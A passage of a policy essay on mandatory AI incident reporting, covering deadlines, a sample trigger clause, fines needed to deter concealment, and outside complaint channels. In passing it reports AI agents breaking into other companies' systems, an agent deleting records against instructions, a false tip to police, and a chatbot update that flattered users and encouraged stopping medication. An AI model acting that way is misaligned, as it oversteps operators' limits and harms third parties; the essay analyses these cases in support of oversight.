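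Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will also have little to cover until the AI Act's duties for those systems take effect. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

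A single word in the right-hand column can matter more than the number of days. "Determines" is riskier than "discovers", because a firm can investigate for weeks before it determines anything. The California Assembly's analysis says SB 53's 15 days run from the incident, but the statute counts from its discovery. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been reportable, a 15-day limit from the event would have expired on August 2, eight weeks before Anthropic found the tip. A limit from discovery would have expired on October 13, six days after Anthropic told the police.

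If the reporting deadline ran from the event, firms could be penalised for not reporting incidents they could not have known about, but if it ran from discovery, slow detection would carry no penalty. One easy remedy is to count from discovery but require firms to report both dates. Anyone could then calculate how long each firm takes to notice its own failures and identify a firm that always takes two months.

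The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns against short deadlines that assume a firm has already found the root cause. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, such deadlines lead to unreliable reports or impossible workloads.

Splitting the report in two meets this objection. California's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. The EU also accepts an incomplete first report. A firm can supply the information on California's form within three days of discovering the problem, so the 15 days allowed under SB 53 look generous.

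### Three cases under every rule

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a man dies by suicide after weeks of conversation with a popular chatbot that runs on a frontier model and discouraged him from telling his family. In the second, an employer uses a small vendor's hiring system, which unlawfully rejects older applicants. In the third, an accounting firm asks an AI agent to tidy a database, and it deletes a customer's records against instructions.

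The answers below follow from the definitions. Regulators and courts have yet to test most of them.

| Rule | Suicide | Hiring | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU, Article 73 | No, unless the chatbot is high-risk | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Probably not |
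| EU duty on the most powerful general-purpose models | Probably | No | Perhaps, if the damage is serious |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | No | No | No |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary; poor fit | Voluntary; does not fit | Voluntary; fits |

No US rule in the table clearly requires a report of any of the three.

The suicide is one death, far below California's catastrophic threshold. A chatbot that gives terrible answers on the developer's own servers is still under the developer's control in the ordinary sense, though a lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control because the model caused a death while behaving in a way the developer did not want. SB 243, a separate California law on companion chatbots, as signed in 2025, requires annual figures on referrals to crisis services from July 2027, which is different from reporting a death.

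The EU's AI Act does not normally class a general chatbot as high-risk. The chatbot's developer may still have to report the death to the EU's AI Office, because the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that firms can sign gives more detail.

Only Article 73 clearly covers the hiring system. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gave a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach. The vendor would have 15 days to report, or two if the breach was widespread across member states. This duty is weak because the event must infringe the law, and an employer that denies discriminating will also deny that it has anything to report. The vendor may have replaced the system by the time a court decides.

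**The deleted records.** The federal guidance fits this case best, because the agent took a significant action that its operator had forbidden. But the guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train and test agents and only "may" apply to deployers, as *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) also notes. The accounting firm could ignore it without breaking any rule. In Europe, the firm might have to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours if the records held personal data and their loss put people at risk. The authority would file that report under data breaches, where a researcher looking for AI failures might never find it.

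Current proposals in Washington would fill only part of the gap. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie, who supports a federal incident database, suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That would cover the suicide. Reports of near misses and "operational failures", which presumably include the deleted records, would be voluntary, and the hiring system is on neither list.

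### The dispute over near misses

The Frontier Model Forum wants a narrow, precise trigger for mandatory reporting, with most near misses and early warnings left to voluntary exchange. It presented the same distinction between reporting and sharing at a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead each firm to report different things, so nobody can compare the results. In its view, firms will also share less if a warning shared in confidence can trigger a legal duty.

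According to Hoefer's summary, GovAI, a research organisation, wants reporting regimes to cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. It points out that the public learned of recent AI breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, firms' own announcements and the companies the agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the breakouts through them.

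Practice in other industries gives GovAI some support. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules that require blame-free investigation of near misses, and banking rules that treat near misses as data for managing risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges reporting regimes partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses. The federal guidance defines near misses as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

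None of this shows that near-miss reports should be mandatory. Abraham and colleagues would extend Article 73 to every type of incident, but they suggest rewarding firms that disclose near misses voluntarily, with benefits such as protection from liability or credit with the regulator.

The Forum is right about volume. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots gave US users 4 million bad replies about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If each one counted as a near miss, the register would receive about 11,000 reports a day on that subject alone, most of them nearly identical.

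Its voluntary alternative has a serious weakness for a public register, however. Since March 2025 the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reports that this has led to safety improvements. But so far the members have shared the information with one another, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular firm shares everything or almost nothing. A discriminatory hiring system would also not fit any of the three categories. Voluntary reporting has a poor record elsewhere too. In the 2025 hospital study, hospitals voluntarily reported seven of 266 harmful events to outside bodies.

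Part of the dispute comes from narrow definitions of harm. An AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers and compromised them, but nobody was injured, so under an injury-based statute the break-in looks like a near miss. Most people would call it harm if they ran the company. Making AI intrusions into other companies' computers reportable would cover the most worrying recent cases without requiring a report of every odd output.

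Firms could report the remaining near misses as quarterly counts, sorted by type, and describe individual cases voluntarily. A regulator would see a sudden rise without reading thousands of similar accounts. The counts would depend on how well each firm monitored its systems, and a careless firm could report the fewest near misses because it failed to detect them, so the counts would need checking before anyone compared firms.

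### A sample trigger clause

The clause below combines these choices. It would cover all three test cases, as well as the break-in at Hugging Face and the Philadelphia tip.

> 1. An organisation that develops or supplies an AI system, or uses one with customers, patients, job applicants or the public, must notify the register within 72 hours of receiving information that reasonably suggests the system may have caused or contributed to:
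>
>    (a) a death, or an injury that needed medical treatment;
>
>    (b) apparent discrimination against a group that the law protects;
>
>    (c) the loss, corruption or exposure of someone else's records, money or property, unless the organisation fully reversed it within a day; or
>
>    (d) unauthorised access or submission by an AI agent to a computer system outside the organisation, whether or not harm followed.
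>
> 2. If people are still in danger, the limit is 24 hours.
>
> 3. An organisation receives information when it reaches any employee, contractor or automated monitor, or when it would have reached one if the organisation had checked its complaints, support messages, legal claims and safety alerts every week.
>
> 4. The first notice must include the dates of the event and its discovery, the place, the product and version, and the facts known so far. The organisation must then provide a full account within 30 days.
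>
> 5. Giving notice is not an admission of fault, and one organisation's notice does not release another from its duty.
>
> 6. Every three months the organisation must report how many other near misses it recorded, by type.

The time limits are judgements, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. It would also need to decide whether very small deployers should have more time.

| Phrase | Reason |
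|---|---|
| "develops or supplies … or puts one to use" | Covers hospitals, employers and small vendors, and leaves someone responsible when an open-weight model's developer cannot see its use. |
| "reasonably suggests" | A firm cannot wait until it has finished its investigation. |
| "may have caused or contributed to" | A firm cannot avoid reporting because illness, a user's choices or human error also played a part. |
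| "a death, or an injury" | One person's injury is enough, without a catastrophe. |
| "apparent discrimination" | The duty begins before a court has ruled. |
| "unless the organisation fully reversed it within a day" | Keeps out minor mistakes, such as a file quickly restored from a backup. They go into the quarterly count. |
| "unauthorised access or submission" | Covers break-ins and false forms, including those that an attacker provoked with hidden instructions. |
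| "whether or not harm followed" | Makes one dangerous class of near miss mandatory while leaving most others to the count. |
| "If people are still in danger" | A warning is most useful while someone can still act on it. |
| "any employee, contractor or automated monitor" | A firm cannot claim ignorance because the support desk never told the lawyers. |
| "had the organisation checked" | Removes the advantage of not looking, and names the sources so that firms need not read every conversation. |
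| "the dates of the event and its discovery" | Exposes slow detection. |
| "A full account follows" | Allows a fast first notice without demanding a root cause in three days. |
| "does not admit fault" | Lets a firm report an uncertain case without conceding a lawsuit. |
| "does not release another" | Stops a developer and a deployer from each leaving the report to the other. |
| "how many other near misses" | Shows trends without flooding the register. |

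## Making concealment cost more than reporting

A firm with a clear duty to report an incident may still conceal it, depending on how much it would lose by reporting, how much it would lose if caught, and how likely anyone is to find out. But according to one argument in economics, the law may not need to intervene, because customers will assume that a silent firm has something to hide.

### Why silence should give a firm away

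Grossman developed the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose five companies sell similar chatbots to hospitals, and last year their products had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 serious incidents. The hospitals know these five figures but not which company each belongs to. If no company publishes its figure, the hospitals assume each product had four incidents, the average.

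The company with no incidents gains by publishing its record. The other four then average five incidents, so the company with two publishes as well. The remaining three average six, so the company with four publishes, followed by the company with six. Only the worst company stays silent, and the hospitals can work out its figure. Economists call this process unravelling.

It depends on several premises:

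- Each firm knows its own record, and customers know that it does.
- Customers can verify what a firm publishes.
- Publishing costs the firm little.
- Customers notice silence and assume the worst.

AI incidents fit the first three badly. A firm that never reads its logs doesn't know its own record, and may prefer not to know it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Publishing can also be expensive if it leads to lawsuits.

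Verification is the hardest problem. A firm can prove that an incident happened, but it can hardly prove that no others did. A company with no incidents looks the same as one that hid eight, so the chain of voluntary disclosure known as unravelling never starts. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Careful firms therefore have their own reason to want a reporting duty that applies to their competitors.

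Jin and colleagues tested the fourth premise in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, under conditions that favoured unravelling. They paired 324 people over 45 rounds. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. If the theory held, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

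Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of the 2s. In the two versions of the game without feedback, receivers who saw no number guessed about 2.25 on average, so hiding a 2 made sense. In a third version, players learned the true number after every round, and the average guess when senders reported no number fell to 1.9. Play eventually settled into the pattern the theory predicts. Giving players overall statistics late in the session, without round-by-round feedback, did not have the same effect.

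Most of the players were students, and a hospital's purchasing department may be more suspicious than they were. But AI customers rarely get feedback like that in the third version. A hospital that buys a product with an undisclosed fault may never discover the fault, so it has little chance to learn what a supplier's silence means. Jin and colleagues also note that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless required to, even when the city sends them a scorecard to display.

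Firms hide bad news even from investors, who have money at stake. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, against 0.7% for a disclosed one. They interpret the gap as evidence that managers withhold the more serious attacks. Some of it could instead reflect investors' anger at the concealment, and the data cannot include attacks that nobody ever discovered. They also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance one has happened. If AI firms behave the same way, voluntary disclosure will mostly cover failures that outsiders already suspect.

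### What a firm gains by hiding

A simple model shows how large a penalty would have to be. Let L be the cost to the firm if the incident becomes known, including lost customers, damages and a lower share price. Let F be the fine for concealment and p the chance that someone finds out. A firm that reports pays L. A firm that hides the incident pays L + F if someone finds out and nothing if nobody does. On average, hiding is cheaper when

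p(L + F) < L

Suppose a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, and the company expects publicity to cost it $30 million. If it hides the incident, it estimates a 10% chance of discovery. Without a fine, hiding costs an average of $3 million, while reporting costs $30 million. To make hiding cost more than reporting, the fine must exceed $270 million, so that the fine and publicity together cost more than $300 million if the incident is discovered. If the fine is only $1 million, the chance of discovery must exceed about 97%.

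A fine can deter concealment at a much lower chance of discovery if reporting reduces what the incident costs the firm. A firm that reports early may keep some customers who would have left after a cover-up, and a regulator can treat it more leniently. If reporting halves the cost to $15 million, a $1 million fine is enough to make concealment the more expensive choice when the chance of discovery exceeds 48%.

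| Chance of discovery | Fine needed if reporting costs $30 million | Fine needed if reporting costs $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270 million | $120 million |
| 25% | $90 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $30 million | Any fine |
| 75% | $10 million | None |
| 90% | $3.3 million | None |

Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 25%, for instance through audits, cuts the necessary fine by two-thirds. This matters because a firm cannot pay more than it has. For a start-up with $20 million in the bank, the threat of a $270 million fine is no worse than the threat of bankruptcy.

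In the model, a firm calmly weighs its average costs, which may make firms look more honest than they are. An executive who expects to leave within two years may not care about a discovery in year three. A start-up about to raise money may accept a large future loss to avoid a smaller one this month. But some people report because they think it is right, and a cover-up usually requires several employees to keep quiet.

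### The fines in the new state laws

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and failing to report an incident is a violation (California Business and Professions Code, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

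Both states had considered much larger fines. The California Legislature's analysis shows that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York's amendment cut its fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the $30 million incident above, the chance of discovery would have to exceed the following levels:

| Maximum fine | Law | If reporting costs $30 million | If reporting costs $15 million |
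|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53; RAISE Act, first violation | 97% | 48% |
| $3 million | RAISE Act, later violations | 91% | 45% |
| $10 million | Earlier versions of both, first violation | 75% | 38% |
| $30 million | Earlier RAISE Act, later violations | 50% | 25% |

Even the earlier fines would have left a firm with good reason to hide an incident it had a fair chance of keeping secret. The current fines do very little to deter this, because they apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

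A flat maximum fine is also least effective for the worst incidents. If publicity would cost a firm $500,000, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper than concealment once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. If publicity would cost $1 billion, the same fine does so only when the chance exceeds 99.9%. Yet SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, where publicity is likely to cost the most.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model therefore faces no fine under this clause if it fails to report an incident.

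A legislature could scale fines to the firm's size. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. In the first example, a fine that large would make reporting cheaper than concealment even with a 10% chance of discovery. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which a firm's lawyers would probably not expect.

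Daily fines are another option, because they grow for as long as the firm stays silent. When NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021, it could seek up to $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a company that hid a single crash for a year would owe at most about $8.4 million, far below the ceiling. At $1 million a day, the fine for one hidden incident would reach $270 million in about nine months.

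### Rewarding firms that come forward

A regulator can also make reporting cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals faces a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the fine for a self-reported spill is slightly under $100,000, the factory will report. The expected fine for a spill barely changes, so the law deters spills about as well as before. The government saves the expense of finding the spill, and the factory pays a known amount instead of risking a $1 million fine.

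The discount is a weaker incentive to report AI incidents. In the factory example, the government sets the whole penalty, so it can reduce it as far as it likes. When a chatbot harms someone, much of the cost to the firm comes from customers, investors and courts, and a regulator cannot waive that. Forgiving a $1 million fine hardly helps a company that expects to lose $30 million in business. AI regulators therefore need a credible threat against firms that hide incidents, as well as leniency for those that report.

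Experience with US environmental law supports combining enforcement with leniency for companies that report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and corrects it. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the policy if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Toffel and Short later found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that companies that had reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

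However, leniency may mostly attract confessions to small offences. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the Audit Policy were typically minor compared with those the agency uncovered itself. A company loses little by confessing to a late form, but a large toxic release may still seem worth hiding. An AI regulator that offers leniency should therefore check what kinds of incident firms confess to, since the number of reports could rise while serious failures stay hidden.

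### How aviation protects the people who report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential channel for pilots and other aviation workers, has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute its success partly to the fact that NASA runs it. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, so it handed the system to NASA, which cannot. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

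The FAA also offers limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it does not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity does not apply to crimes or accidents, or to a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

A pilot's licence is valuable, so a promise not to suspend it is a strong reason to report. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear retaliation from their employer, which a government promise not to prosecute doesn't prevent. Employees who report against their firm's wishes need whistleblower protection instead.

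The ASRS model has also failed elsewhere. The US railway regulator set up a similar confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a scheme. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Their industry also has almost no unions, whereas unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes.

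Even a successful copy of aviation's incident reporting system would be a poor public register for AI. Removing names from reports works well when the lesson is that two runway signs look alike, because every pilot can use that lesson. But a hospital choosing between two AI products needs to know which one left allergies out of patients' summaries.

### A duty to report without punishment

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, but reporters can also be protected when reporting is a legal duty. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to report listed events that may pose a significant safety risk. They have 72 hours from becoming aware of an event to report it, and their organisation then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. A separate voluntary system takes reports of everything else.

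The regulation protects people who report and anyone their reports mention. Employers may not penalise them because of a report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they learned about only from a report. The official databases leave out personal details. Staff who think their employer has broken these rules can complain to a national body. The protection does not cover anyone who acted wilfully or severely disregarded an obvious risk. European aviation calls this approach "just culture".

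*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) cites the aviation regulation as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing whoever makes them, and suggests that a similar approach could support Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. However, the aviation regulation mainly protects individual workers, while Article 73 requires firms to report. A mechanic who admits to leaving a bolt loose may lose a job, whereas a company that admits to releasing a faulty product faces a business loss and may have made money from the product before reporting the fault. Article 73 could protect a company's employees as the aviation regulation does, without giving the company the same immunity.

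The regulation also keeps individual reports confidential. It shows that a government can require people to report mistakes without punishing them, but not that they would report as freely if the public could read their reports.

### Do mandates make reports less candid?

Critics of mandatory reporting worry that lawyers will end up writing the reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that broad disclosure mandates can backfire, produce information of little use and open the way to lawsuits. Wei and Heim's review contains some evidence for these concerns. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which a plaintiff obtains documents from the other side. Other researchers have found that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they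 fear the records will be used against them in court.

Some car manufacturers also gave NHTSA misleading or confusing answers, and denied that faults were safety issues, when the rules were unclear about which documents on possible defects they had to hand over. One later issued a recall for the same faults. The mandate had produced answers of little use, though a clearer rule would have left less room for evasion.

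Other evidence shows that mandates bring in reports that regulators would not otherwise receive. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) notes that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After its 2021 reporting order, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation in under two years. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because an investigation takes far more work than a report and the number of such cars was growing. But a twelvefold difference in a shorter period is hard to explain without the order.

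The 2025 hospital study suggests the same. Hospitals disclosed to outside bodies a third of the recorded events that they had to report, but only 9% of the others. The numbers are small, and the reportable events may have differed in other ways. Even with a legal duty, hospitals did not report most of the events they had to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggests combining a mandate with legal protections or other incentives.

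Mandates may also change what firms do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting, though Kesari's figures are not direct evidence of this.

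Much of the concern about candour applies only to the part of a report where engineers explain why the safeguard failed or admit that they had seen a warning. A firm doesn't need courage to state the date of an incident, the product and version, and what happened to the user, and a regulator can check these facts against logs and complaints. US law makes a similar distinction for air crashes. Plaintiffs claiming damages can use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators as evidence, but not the Board's own report, which includes its conclusion about the cause.

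An AI law could follow the same pattern by requiring firms to report the facts and protecting a separate analysis of causes. Jeanmarie, who supports a federal incident database, argues that reporting can help a firm in court because it documents that the firm monitored its product and learned from failures. This is true only if the firm acted on what it learned, because a report of a fault it left in place would document its negligence.

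### Combining a duty with a voluntary channel

Mandatory reporting misses incidents that lawmakers did not foresee when they defined what must be reported, so Dixon and Frase would add voluntary and public channels. Wei and Heim found that across nine industries, including nuclear power, rail and medicine, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Most researchers think near-miss systems should not punish the reporter.

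One system rarely works for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A regulator that can fine a firm can enforce a duty to report, but it is less likely to hear about embarrassing mistakes voluntarily. The voluntary channel therefore works better under a separate body with no power to punish. NASA filled this role in aviation, which it understood but did not regulate, and AI has no obvious equivalent. NIST has the technical knowledge and does not regulate AI, but it would find anonymity harder to promise. NASA could promise it partly because thousands of pilots might have sent any given report. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed technical account may identify the firm even without its name.

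California has a modest version of this combination. SB 53 requires reports on frontier models and, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving other models. It also allows the state to review reports from the public. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the encouragement, and that provision offers no reward for following it.

Bommasani and colleagues also support combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. But they suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its product sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would weaken the register, because incidents after release are often the ones that testing missed, and the exemption would remove the reports that could show whether the tests had worked.

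A firm could also misuse the voluntary channel by reporting a serious incident there and then claiming the whole matter is confidential. The law can prevent this by stating that a confidential report never satisfies the duty to report publicly. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the firm must put the incident on the public register within the deadline, whatever it has already told the confidential body. The voluntary channel would then hold near misses and engineers' candid accounts of causes.

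### What protection should never cover

The protections given to reports should not keep the basic facts of serious harm confidential. Otherwise, a firm could legally conceal an incident by reporting it.

A firm should also lose protection if it reports an incident only after someone else has found out. The Audit Policy requires a company to disclose a violation before the government or another party would probably have discovered it. Without such a condition, a company could hide every incident until a journalist called, then report it and claim the discount. A firm should lose protection for filing false reports or deleting logs too, since both reduce the chance of discovery, on which the fines depend.

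Neither aviation scheme protects deliberate or reckless conduct, and AI firms have no better claim to such protection. If engineers warn that a model encourages self-harm and executives release it unchanged, reporting the first death should not excuse that decision. Protection for repeated failures should also be limited. The Audit Policy generally excludes a violation that the same facility has already committed within three years, which stops a company from repeatedly reporting a violation instead of paying to fix it.

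Finally, immunity should not extend to claims by people the AI system injured. When a regulator waives a fine, the public gives up some money in exchange for information, but a law that blocks a lawsuit deprives the injured person of compensation and may give them nothing in return. A court can keep a firm's protected analysis out of evidence and still let the injured person's family obtain the conversation, the safety alerts and the records of who saw them.

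## Taking reports from people outside the firm

A fine for concealing incidents deters a firm only if someone is likely to find out. Reports from users, patients, workers and researchers make discovery more likely if they go to a channel the firm does not run and cannot filter.

Suppose a fault in a chatbot harms 200 people, and each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For a firm that expects publicity to cost $30 million, a fine above about $4.6 million would then make concealment more expensive, on average, than disclosure. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine had to exceed $270 million. The lower figure is optimistic because a regulator may not act on a single complaint. If the fault harms only five people, the chance of a report falls to about 5%, so outside reports are much better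 at exposing common faults than rare ones.

Users sometimes notice faults that a developer's tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI noticed because so many people posted about the same problem. Social media is a poor way to detect faults that affect few people or are too dull to post about.

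Discrimination is especially hard to spot from a single case. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) explains that someone who is refused a loan cannot tell whether the refusal is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. The bank could look for the pattern in its own records, but anyone else would need an outside channel that collects complaints from many applicants.

Reporting a problem through a firm's own complaint channel may be the quickest way to get it fixed, but the firm then decides who else hears about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and databases. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports.

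### How the US financial complaint system works

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began taking complaints in 2011 and now covers banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus. Credit bureaus are the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. The Bureau explained most of the design in the CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Data* (2013), and added narratives two years later. The process has six steps:

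1. The consumer names the company, describes the problem and affirms that the account is true to the best of their knowledge. The Bureau asks for an account number or, failing that, a document such as a statement or receipt.
2. The Bureau forwards the complaint. In 2025 it sent 97% of forwarded complaints within a day, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).
3. The company checks that the person is a customer. It has 15 days to object that the complaint concerns a different company or a stranger.
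4. The company answers the consumer and the Bureau within 15 days, or within 60 if it explains the delay. It also records whether it gave the consumer money, another remedy or only an explanation.
5. The company may add a public reply, which appears beside the complaint.
6. The consumer chooses whether to let the Bureau publish the narrative, and the Bureau removes personal details first.

The last step no longer has any effect because the Bureau has stopped publishing narratives, according to *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026).

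The Bureau checks that the person complaining dealt with the company, but not that the story is true. Trade associations objected in 2013 that unverified complaints would mislead the public. The Bureau answered that Congress had told it to use complaints to set its priorities, and that companies said they learned from them, so the public could too. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, rates the narratives above online reviews because the Bureau published none until the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer.

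If a company ignores a complaint, the Bureau still lists it in the database, marked as lacking a timely response. In 2025 companies answered 99.6% of complaints on time, but 31% of student loan complaints got no timely response. According to Pluta, however, a company could still have kept the narrative private by never confirming that the person was its customer. A register for AI should treat silence after the deadline as confirmation.

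The customer test would exclude many people whom AI harms. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers, and a job applicant rejected by a vendor's software has no contract with that vendor. The Bureau faced a smaller version of this problem with people who had no account number because their credit applications had been denied. It relied on their correspondence with the company instead. An AI register could likewise accept a rejection letter, a screenshot or a police record as evidence that the system affected the person.

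### What MedWatch does differently

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes reports about drugs, devices and other medical products through its MedWatch programme. It offers one voluntary form for health professionals and a plainer one for patients and their relatives. Companies and hospitals with a legal duty to report use a third form.

Patients reporting to the FDA describe what happened, when, how serious it was, which product they used and what other medicines they were taking. Patients and professionals use separate forms, but both report whether the problem stopped when the patient came off the product and whether it returned when the patient started again. These answers help an analyst judge the cause. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the product was to blame, and can ask the FDA not to give their name to the manufacturer.

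The CFPB's process is designed to get an answer for one customer, whereas the FDA's MedWatch is designed to find patterns across many patients, so a patient who uses it shouldn't expect the manufacturer to reply. An AI register needs to accept reports from anyone with a suspicion, as MedWatch does. It also needs the CFPB's power to send a report to the firm and record whether the firm answered, because much of the evidence is on the firm's servers.

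### Joining what the user knows to what the firm knows

A patient can identify a batch of medicine from the lot number on the box, but a chatbot's user usually sees a brand name and cannot tell which version of the model replied. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms in the survey ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for other details.

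| Detail | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|
| Product, date, what the person typed and saw | User |
| Harm, and what the person did because of the answer | User, relative or doctor |
| Whether AI took part in a decision, and whether staff checked it | Deployer |
| Instructions added to the model | Deployer or developer |
| Model version, settings, safety alerts, recent changes | Developer |

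A report number can connect these details. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the body receiving a first report should give it a number, so that later reports about the same incident can refer to it. A law could go further and attach duties to the number:

1. The register issues the number and sends it to every firm named in the report, with the conversation link or other reference.
2. Within two days, each firm locks the matching records, including the conversation, the model version, the instructions, the settings and any safety alerts.
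3. Within 15 days, the firm supplies the technical details, or explains how it searched and why it found no match.
4. If the firm does neither, the register treats the report as matched and records that the firm did not answer.

The number would also record the date the firm learned of the problem. If the report reasonably suggests an injury or a death, the 72-hour deadline in the sample trigger clause starts when the number arrives, and the firm cannot later claim it was not told.

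US investigators can already require a communications provider to keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order. A report number would give an ordinary user a similar power to preserve evidence, without giving the user or the register access to anyone else's conversations. The firm could release the reported conversation if the user consented. If the user has died, relatives may have no right to consent, so the firm should keep the records locked until the estate or a court decides whether to release them.

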